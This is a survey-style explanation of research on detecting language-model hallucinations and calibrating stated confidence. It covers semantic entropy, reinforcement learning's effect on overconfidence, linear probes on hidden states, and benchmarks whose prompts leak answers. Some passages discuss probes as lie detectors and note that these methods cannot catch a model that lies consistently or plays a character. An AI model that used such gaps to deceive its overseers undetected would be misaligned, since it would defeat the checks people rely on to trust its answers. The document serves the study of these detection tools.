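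Researchers disagree about how much these percentages reveal about a particular answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, particularly for reasoning models, though confidence changed too little between easy and hard questions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a single task, identifying which text a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence carried no useful information about which answers were right. The models did differ reliably in average confidence. When results from several models are pooled, confidence will appear to track accuracy if the more accurate models are also more confident. The two papers also used very different tasks, so neither result settles how stated confidence behaves in general.

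A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked to express it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that a model that should have been uncertain wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. For these models, the entropy of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did.

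### What post-training does to calibration

As OpenAI found with GPT-4, later training can weaken the calibration that pretraining produces. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are also calibrated on the meaning of their answers. They grouped repeated answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence, which would be 50% for the 5/3/2 split in the sotorasib example. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned before answering were not reliably calibrated.

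One argument is that pretraining corrects simple miscalibration because this improves the model's predictions. But to correct its confidence in the meaning of its answer, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach. A model that works out a sum step by step may not be able to.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, creates a different incentive. Suppose a model can't tell two answers apart except that A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Training on correct answers teaches it to produce A 60% of the time. If it instead earns 1 point for each correct answer and produces A with probability q, its average reward is:

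0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so a model that always answers A gets the most reward, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. Ten repeated answers would then all be A, and semantic entropy would be 0. Training may not reach this extreme, but Xie and colleagues argue that it pushes probabilities towards it. They make a similar argument about direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another.

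The experiments mostly agree that reinforcement learning leaves models overconfident, but differ on whether it causes the problem or merely fails to fix it. Xie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable in Qwen3-4B. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that it left confidence almost unchanged, clustered near 100%, while making models about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that some forms of post-training also weaken the signs of uncertainty in a model's hidden states. If so, better questioning would not recover them.

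Xie and colleagues repaired much of the damage. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on correct answers, using the model's own solutions for the open-ended tasks. Expected calibration error fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points, and average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

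Developers can also reward calibration during reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such reward, called RLCR, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence:

R = z − (c − z)²

A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and its value is then p². The reward therefore favours both greater accuracy and honest statements of confidence. This training learns only from the confidence values the model produces during training, so if the model almost always writes "95%", there are few alternatives to reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding accuracy and calibration together forces a trade-off between them, and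 proposes separating the two signals.

It is hard to know how far leading developers have adopted such methods. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### When the model is sure and wrong

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors on errors that a model repeats every time and on errors that vary, using four models and two datasets. They took 15 extra samples for each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs.

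| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. Its score can even fall below 0.5, since some correct answers vary between samples and so look more suspicious than the errors. The decline in the other two methods is more informative, because they don't compare samples.

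In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) took ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on one dataset and found that the model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations in identical words. The share repeated with the same meaning must be at least as high. They then trained models to vary their phrasing, which also made wrong answers vary more in meaning. With the threshold set to pass 80% of correct answers, semantic entropy missed 19% of hallucinations on one dataset, down from 34%, and 22% on another, down from 30%. The training sometimes reduced accuracy on trivia questions, and it requires access to the model's parameters.

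A false document can also make a model confident in a wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions so that they pointed to plausible wrong answers. They looked at questions that three models usually got right without any passage and usually got wrong with the misleading one. On these questions, the models' uncertainty scores stayed low and became more tightly clustered, most strongly in Gemma3-12B, even though the passages conflicted with what the models had learned.

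In the prompt for using passages, the models were instructed to rely strictly on the sources provided. They were therefore confident about what the passage claimed, and their answers were faithful to it but false. When someone uses a model to answer questions from a collection of documents, low uncertainty doesn't protect them against errors in those documents.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describe the general problem mathematically. Let C record whether an answer is correct, let S be a detector's score, and let p be the share of answers that are correct. They proved that:

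|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I(C, S) / (2p(1 − p)) )

The mutual information I(C, S) measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. If half the answers are correct and the mutual information is 0.005 nats, the AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The entropy of token probabilities can also carry almost no information about correctness. In one construction, a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer at one key word and then continues routinely. The entropies along the two answers are the same, so they can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

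In experiments by Srey and colleagues, the same measure often worked on one dataset and failed on another. Semantic entropy had surprisingly low AUROCs, from 0.37 to 0.61, for three models on three datasets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 0.41 to 0.55, whereas Li and colleagues got 0.73 to 0.78 before any extra training, with different models of similar size. Differences in the models or in how the teams implemented the method may explain part of the gap. Srey and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show how often the measures fail on the largest models.

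They also trained a small network to convert each score into a probability of being correct, using answers labelled correct or incorrect. On average, this reduced the calibration error of one model, Ministral-3-8B, by 17 to 27 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but raised its AUROC by only 3 to 5 points. Converting a score can correct its scale, and sometimes how it ranks answers, but can't add information the score lacked.

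These methods cannot detect a consistent lie, for the same reason they cannot detect a consistent mistake. The lying model in the sotorasib example might answer G12D in all ten runs, with high token probabilities and a semantic entropy of 0. Asking the model how confident it is may not help, because the instructions that produce the false answer can also produce a false confidence percentage. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect systematic deception.

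### The cost of asking again

Semantic entropy with ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping the answers by meaning adds more. If all ten answers differ in meaning, there are 45 pairs to compare, with up to two entailment checks for each. Checking the 1,908 sentences in SelfCheckGPT's original test against 20 samples each required 38,160 judgements. For a model that reasons at length, each sample may also require a new chain of reasoning.

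Fewer samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues used 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between their scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The yes-or-no method of Xie and colleagues needs only one extra token. Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer's hidden states.

### Deciding when to abstain

Uncertainty measures are most useful for deciding which questions a model should not answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When it answers them again, 20 of the 30 wrong answers change, and so do 10 of the right ones. If the system abstains whenever the answer changes, it answers 70 questions and gets 60 right, which raises accuracy from 70% to 86%. However, it loses 10 correct answers and still gives the 10 wrong answers that didn't change.

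Farquhar and colleagues measured this benefit by removing the most uncertain answers and calculating the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy did better than the other methods on average across the five question datasets. On the GPT-4 biographies, it was the best method when the system kept at least 80% of the claims, but P(True) was slightly better when the system kept fewer. The two-answer remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested on newer models is a minimal version of the same approach.

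Better calibration on the questions at hand is useful even when it doesn't improve how well a system ranks its answers by confidence. A good ranking is enough for a system that drops its most doubtful 20% of answers, but one that should answer only when it is at least 90% sure also needs calibration, because an overconfident model will pass the threshold too often.

A model with low confidence can look up background text instead of declining to answer. When Xie and colleagues had a model look up text only in such cases, it gained 95% of the maximum possible improvement in accuracy on TriviaQA while making 58% of the look-ups.

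## Experiments with probes that read the model's internal states

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again won't reveal the error. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the model's hidden states, using probes. A probe needs only one answer and often beats the uncertainty measures on material similar to its training examples. How well it does on other material depends on whether it has learned to recognise falsehood, the model's lack of knowledge or a way of wording sentences.

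### How to build a probe

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which takes four steps to build:

1. Collect answers and label each one true or false.
2. Run each answer through the model and save the hidden state, h, at one layer. Researchers often use the last token, because the model computes its hidden state from all the tokens before it.
3. Find weights, w, and a constant, b, that give false answers a high score and true answers a low one in the formula below.
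4. Choose a threshold using answers that played no part in the fitting. One option is the score that only 10% of true answers exceed.

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant, b. The logistic sigmoid, σ, turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, and b was −1. The total would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62.

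The loss is −ln p for a false answer and −ln(1 − p) for a true one, where p is the probe's score. A score of 0.62 gives a loss of about 0.5 if the answer is false and about 1.0 if it is true. Fitting adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss, usually with an extra penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, a probe could memorise a few hundred examples, because each hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers.

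The best layer to probe varies between models. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found the strongest signal in layers 13 to 18 of 32 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and in layers 19 to 25 of 28 for a Qwen model. Non-linear probes rarely raised the AUROC by more than 0.01 over linear ones.

A probe might also find patterns that have nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for telling true statements about animals from false ones then had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The information the probes read in the trained model therefore came from its training.

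### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

Many probe experiments use short answers to single questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in long answers, which often mix true and false details. They focused on entities such as names, dates and references, because these have clear boundaries in the text. They had models write detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated unless its label was "Supported".

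Every token took the label of its entity, which causes a problem when only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the only wrong token may be the final "02". The researchers therefore scored each entity by its highest-scoring token, so token scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give an entity score of 0.9. In simplified form, the training cost was:

cost = (1 − ω) × (cost of token scores) + ω × (cost of entity scores)

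The researchers raised ω from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe learned from every token, but later it could flag a wrong year without also giving "born" a high score. Because the probe scores each token as the model produces it, a system can flag an invented name before the answer is finished.

A second version added adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers. Adapters change the hidden states to make them easier for the probe to read, but they can also change what the model writes. With a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about as well as before, and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.89.

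The table shows results for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of hallucinations caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Test material | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
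| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The training data contained no HealthBench or MATH answers, so the probes had learned something that carried over to new subjects. The comparison with semantic entropy is less conclusive. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues generated ten continuations from the point just before each entity. Farquhar and colleagues had instead written questions about each claim, and their method might have done better. The trivia test was also relatively easy, since it included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Even so, for Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary entropy of the token probabilities did slightly better on this test than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92).

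Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for practical use. They built a system that stopped and abstained when any token's score passed a threshold, but it had to give up about half of its correct answers to reduce hallucinations meaningfully. The method is also less suited to detecting false relationships between real things, such as the wrong year for a real scientist's election to a real academy, because no single entity is invented.

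### How label errors limit a probe

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, which may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in several ways. In one check, a person looked up 50 entities without seeing the labels and agreed with 84% of the labels. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities it checked. The researchers warn that errors in real model output may be harder to find than the planted ones.

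The labelling system correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out as an entity, but it didn't pick out the other 19.4%. In training, these missed errors count as harmless background text, though with a tenth of the weight of an entity. In testing, they don't count at all. A recall of 72% therefore covers only the hallucinations that the labelling system flagged, not all those in the text.

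Wrongly flagged entities affect the score more directly. Suppose the system labels 1,000 entities, of which 200 are false. It flags all 200, but also 126 (15.8%) of the 800 sound ones, so 39% of the 326 flagged entities are sound. A perfect detector would score every false entity 1 and every sound one 0. A random flagged entity would then score higher than a random unflagged one 61% of the time and tie with it 39% of the time. A tie counts as half, so the perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.81. If half the entities were false, it would be 0.93.

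A probe could beat a perfect detector on this test by learning which correct entities the labelling system tends to flag. These may well include obscure ones, since Claude had instructions to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when in doubt. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore measures agreement with the labelling system, and part of that agreement may come from a tendency in both to flag obscure facts. Nobody can tell how large that part is without better labels.

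### One shift in the average hidden state

To find out what probes pick up, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the average hidden state for hallucinated answers with the average for factual ones. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction, δ:

δ = (average h for hallucinated answers) − (average h for factual answers)

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for hallucinated answers and (1, 2) for factual ones. Then δ, the difference between these averages, is (2, −1). An answer's score is the sum of the numbers in its hidden state, each multiplied by the matching number in δ. The hallucinated average scores 5 and the factual average scores 0, so an answer at (2.5, 1.5), which scores 3.5, looks more like a hallucination.

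Across three models and three datasets, this single direction had an average AUROC of 0.834. A probe using the whole hidden state reached 0.928, or 0.952 with a penalty on large weights, and none of twelve more complicated designs did better. When the researchers removed δ from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499. The 0.834 is better evidence than this drop that one shift carries most of the signal, because removing δ makes the two averages equal, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use.

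The direction differed for each dataset. The average cosine between directions was about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A probe fitted to one dataset may therefore use the wrong direction for another.

The models in these experiments also read factual and hallucinated answers supplied by the datasets instead of writing their own. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but the direction δ found there scored 0.477 on answers the model had written itself. The signs of error may therefore differ when a model reads a false sentence and when it writes one, and people who use chatbots need a detector that works when the model is writing. Faults in benchmarks with paired answers can also inflate scores.

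### Which training choices help a probe transfer

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the main choices in building a probe one at a time, across five models and seven question datasets. On familiar material, linear probes on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat. Between 128 and 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. Labels from a language model that judged the meaning of an answer worked better than labels based on overlapping words. Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation before its answer generally made the probe worse.

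Probes scored lower on new datasets, and lower still when the type of question also changed. In these tests, more flexible probes usually did worse than linear ones, probably because they had learned quirks of the training data. Probes given compact inputs, such as the model's ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how spread out its hidden states were, lost less performance than probes given raw hidden states. So the probe with the best score on one benchmark may be a poor choice for other material.

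The researchers then trained probes on short benchmark answers and tested them on individual claims from long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. The best of these probes were, on average across subjects, roughly as good as the best methods that needed no training, including semantic entropy with five samples. No type of method was consistently best, and some probes performed close to chance on some subjects.

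Obeso and colleagues found that probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the other way round. On short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes, but on long answers, probes trained only on short ones were about 0.10 behind. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but this gap suggests that they are a poor substitute for the more expensive long-answer labels. Once trained, probes take little computation to run. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found probes competitive with methods that needed up to 100 times as much computation.

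### Errors that look like knowledge inside the model

A language model may give Portland as Brenda Johnston's birthplace when it has no information about her. It may also give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together, although he was born in Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes can detect both kinds of error. They blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the answer probabilities more than it did for an average correct answer, they concluded that the error came from the model's associations with the name.

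For Llama-3-8B, probes had an AUROC of 0.93 on errors without such an association, but only 0.69 on errors that came from one. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error, so a lack of suitable training examples doesn't explain the gap. Using the answer's probability to detect errors worked even less well, with an AUROC of 0.49 on Llama's errors that came from an association.

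Hidden states therefore seem to show mainly whether the model is recalling something, and only weakly whether what it recalls is true. In the sotorasib example, a probe would be more likely to catch "G12D" if the model had confabulated it than if the model had learned it from a mistaken text. Association errors were also more common for famous subjects, making up nearly 30% of errors for the most-viewed Wikipedia subjects and about 1% for the least-viewed. Readers may be least inclined to check answers about famous people, but for those answers the lack of a warning from a probe is the least reliable sign of accuracy.

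A probe may score well without using any information about what the model knows. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that flags every history question will get a respectable score. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated how much of a detector's performance came from the question alone, and concluded that existing methods rely heavily on such shortcuts. The methods that relied on them failed to generalise to new material.

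### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer while a probe on its hidden states points to the right one. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that the model knows the truth but lies. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations. In their example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives a 90% probability that this answer is wrong.

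They sorted disagreements between the probe and the model's own answers by how confident each was. They used "deception" when the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, without implying any intent. They used "confabulation", more narrowly than others in the field do, when the model was wrong and the probe was unsure. They used "heterogeneity" when probes did better on some questions and the model's own answers did better on others.

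Most disagreements between the model and the probe occurred when at least one of them had low confidence. Disagreements in which both had high confidence were common on only one of the three datasets, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On science questions, probes of GPT-J were right 88.6% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 84.1% of the time. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained information that the other lacked.

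The probes' advantage came partly from being trained on labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and weak models, so these proportions may not hold for newer ones. But the alternative explanations are still possible, and anyone who treats a disagreement between a probe and the model's output as evidence of lying has to rule them out.

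### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe that recognises truth should label "The earth orbits the sun" as true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30B. Final-layer probes trained on statements about other topics classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such facts, accuracy fell to 41%, worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53%.

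They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022 that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, with scores p₊ and p₋, and minimises:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one score is close to 0. A probe that detected truth would meet both conditions, but so would one that detected the word "not". In the final layer, the probes gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not the statements were true. Their accuracy was 55%.

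Levinstein and Herrmann think better training data would help but not solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements they already know to be true or false, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. A probe could learn to detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" and still score well. The difference would appear only on disputed or unknown statements, where people would most like to use the probe.

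Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Reversing his advice produces excellent forecasts, but he doesn't believe them. To count as a belief, they argue, the information must also affect what the model does. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence of such an effect. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along δ made its answers less truthful, and removing that direction made them more truthful. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but it could still represent something that only usually accompanies falsehood.

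Two papers respond to the finding that probes can fail on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, designed a classifier to handle negation and report 94% accuracy in telling simple true statements from false ones. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to weak models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

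Probes also do worse after other changes of wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typing errors to statements, reordered them in the style of the film character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so the probes could adapt to the changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original statements and fell as the text became less like ordinary training text. It fell even on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline. Larger models were not clearly more robust, so greater capability alone may not make probes reliable.

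Levinstein and Herrmann worried that a probe might track what a particular person believes, and this worry has also proved realistic. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many probes for lying failed when models played characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists.

The evidence as a whole suggests that probes detect a mixture of things. On obscure facts, they mostly detect the model's lack of knowledge, which is useful. On simple statements, capable models seem to have some representation of truth that still holds when a statement is negated. Neither result justifies treating a probe's score as the probability that a given sentence is false.

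### Reading a different model's hidden states

Outsiders cannot probe a closed model, but they can give its answer to an open model and probe that model's hidden states. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this for answers based on supplied documents. An observer model with 3 to 14 billion parameters read the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. A linear probe then estimated whether the answer contained anything the documents didn't support.

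The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers from six models, including GPT-4. On 2,700 other answers from the same models, AUROCs ranged from 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which observer model's hidden states the probe read. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. When asked directly whether the answer was supported, the observers reached only 0.418 to 0.728, so their hidden states contained information that their replies did not. But the probe only compares an answer with the documents, so it won't flag a false claim that the answer copies faithfully from them. At its standard threshold, it also did much worse on the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers.

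A model used to check another model's claims about the world has to rely on the facts it has learned. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five open models and had each model read the others' answers. AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, while answers written by larger models were harder to judge, perhaps because they contained correct facts that the model reading them hadn't learned. Using a small open model to check a leading closed one therefore combines both disadvantages.

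The observer's hidden states also contain no record of how the other model produced its answer. An observer that has learned that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C may react to "G12D" the same way whether the other model guessed, repeated an error from its training or lied.

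## Side-by-side tests of detectors and faults in the benchmarks

Most papers that introduce a detector test it on models, questions and labels that its inventors chose, so the published scores are hard to compare. Three studies from 2026 each ran many detectors under the same conditions. Probes trained on labelled answers usually scored highest, but no method did well everywhere. The studies also found faults in popular benchmarks, and two of the studies got opposite results on the same dataset.

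### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code, tool use and other tasks. The researchers ran the full comparison on four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and a partial one on Llama-3.3-70B. Each model wrote its own answers, plus five more per question for the detectors that compare repeated answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each answer against reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

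The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The question-answering column averages eight datasets and the code column two, while the summarisation column comes from one.

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Summarisation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | Repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
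| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | Variation in hidden states across repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| SAPLMA | Probe on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| PRISM | Probe on hidden states, after a prompt about truth | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

EigenScore scored highest of all the detectors on code but was close to chance on summarisation, where no detector scored above 0.68.

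More access to the model did not guarantee better detection. On Llama-3.2-3B, the detectors that use only text, those that use token probabilities and those that use hidden states all averaged 0.66. Individual methods differed widely, however, and the best detectors that use hidden states did have an advantage. Within that group, contrast-consistent search averaged 0.57 across the datasets, while MIND, a small neural network trained on hidden states, averaged 0.75. SAPLMA averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 on the four models.

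Stated confidence was generally weak, averaging 0.58 to 0.64, but it varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.83 on trivia questions and only 0.51 on a multilingual reading test. Li and colleagues conclude that comparing repeated answers is usually more informative than asking the model for a confidence percentage. Their results clearly support this for the two Llama models, where the comparison methods averaged 0.65 to 0.72. On the two Qwen models, those methods averaged 0.59 to 0.63, about the same as stated confidence.

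Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, did worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in earlier studies. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.70, while Obeso and colleagues found 0.81 for the same model on an easier selection of questions. Li and colleagues also took five samples instead of ten, used a different model to group them by meaning, and grouped whole responses. Two long solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same result without each implying everything in the other, which may be why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B.

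Three features of the design affect how far to trust the rankings. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same datasets, which gave the probes an advantage over methods that need no training, and probes often lose accuracy on new material. The researchers also reversed any detector that ranked the test answers the wrong way round, which turns an AUROC of 0.44 into 0.56. A user would not know in advance that a detector needed reversing, so this rule makes weak detectors look slightly better than they are. Finally, some test sets were very small. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, supplied only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the 95% confidence interval for perplexity's AUROC ran from 0.30 to 0.77, so the ranking of detectors on code could easily change with a different sample.

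The detectors differed far more in running time than in accuracy. On four datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for up to 100 examples, while semantic entropy took 444 seconds and had a lower AUROC.

### When the prompt contains the answer

A detector can also score well because the benchmark gives away the answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of answers, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other open models. They found that in four of the six collections, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

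Suppose a dataset pairs the question about sotorasib with the correct answer "KRAS G12C" and the invented answer "KRAS G12D", and a researcher wants to know whether the model's hidden states reveal that the second answer is false. If the prompt already contains both answers, marked as correct and hallucinated, a detector can find the error by matching words. The hidden states will probably reflect that match, and a probe trained on them will appear to detect falsehood. The probe may fail when a doctor asks a chatbot the same question, because that prompt contains no answer key.

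Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured the leak with a baseline that compares only wording. It turns each text into a list of word weights, higher for rarer words, and calculates the cosine similarity between the lists. If all words had equal weight and the reference answer were "KRAS G12C", an identical answer would score 1 and "KRAS G12D" would score 0.5, because it shares one word of two. The baseline doesn't use the model at all, yet it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose answer pairs were generated by ChatGPT. Its AUROC was 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

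The paper's formula defines the similarity only for the hallucinated answer, not for a correct one, so the exact meaning of 0.98 is uncertain. A second test is easier to interpret. It used DRIFT, a probe the researchers had designed, which uses the differences between hidden states at four of the model's upper layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format, but 0.62 when the model wrote fresh answers without the supplied ones in its prompt.

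This is strong evidence that HaluEval, used in this way, can give a mediocre detector a high score. The same doubt applies to Lee and colleagues' mean-shift result, which also came mainly from supplied pairs of answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu go further and attribute much of the field's reported progress to such faults, but their results support this less well. Most of the established methods they tested scored near chance on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt, so the leak did not help them. SAPLMA scored 0.54 in their test but 0.80 on HaluEval questions in *OpenHalDet*, where the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, had to write its own answers. A leak cannot explain why SAPLMA did worse when the answers were available, so differences in the questions, the labels or the implementation must account for at least part of the gap.

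Trained probes did much better on HaluBench, a collection of answers to questions from several fields, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as largely free of leaks because its prompts contain no answers. But their wording baseline scored 0.77 on it, so part of the probes' success may come from wording. The paper also contains conflicting figures, such as 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another for DRIFT on the medical collection, so small differences between its scores are unreliable.

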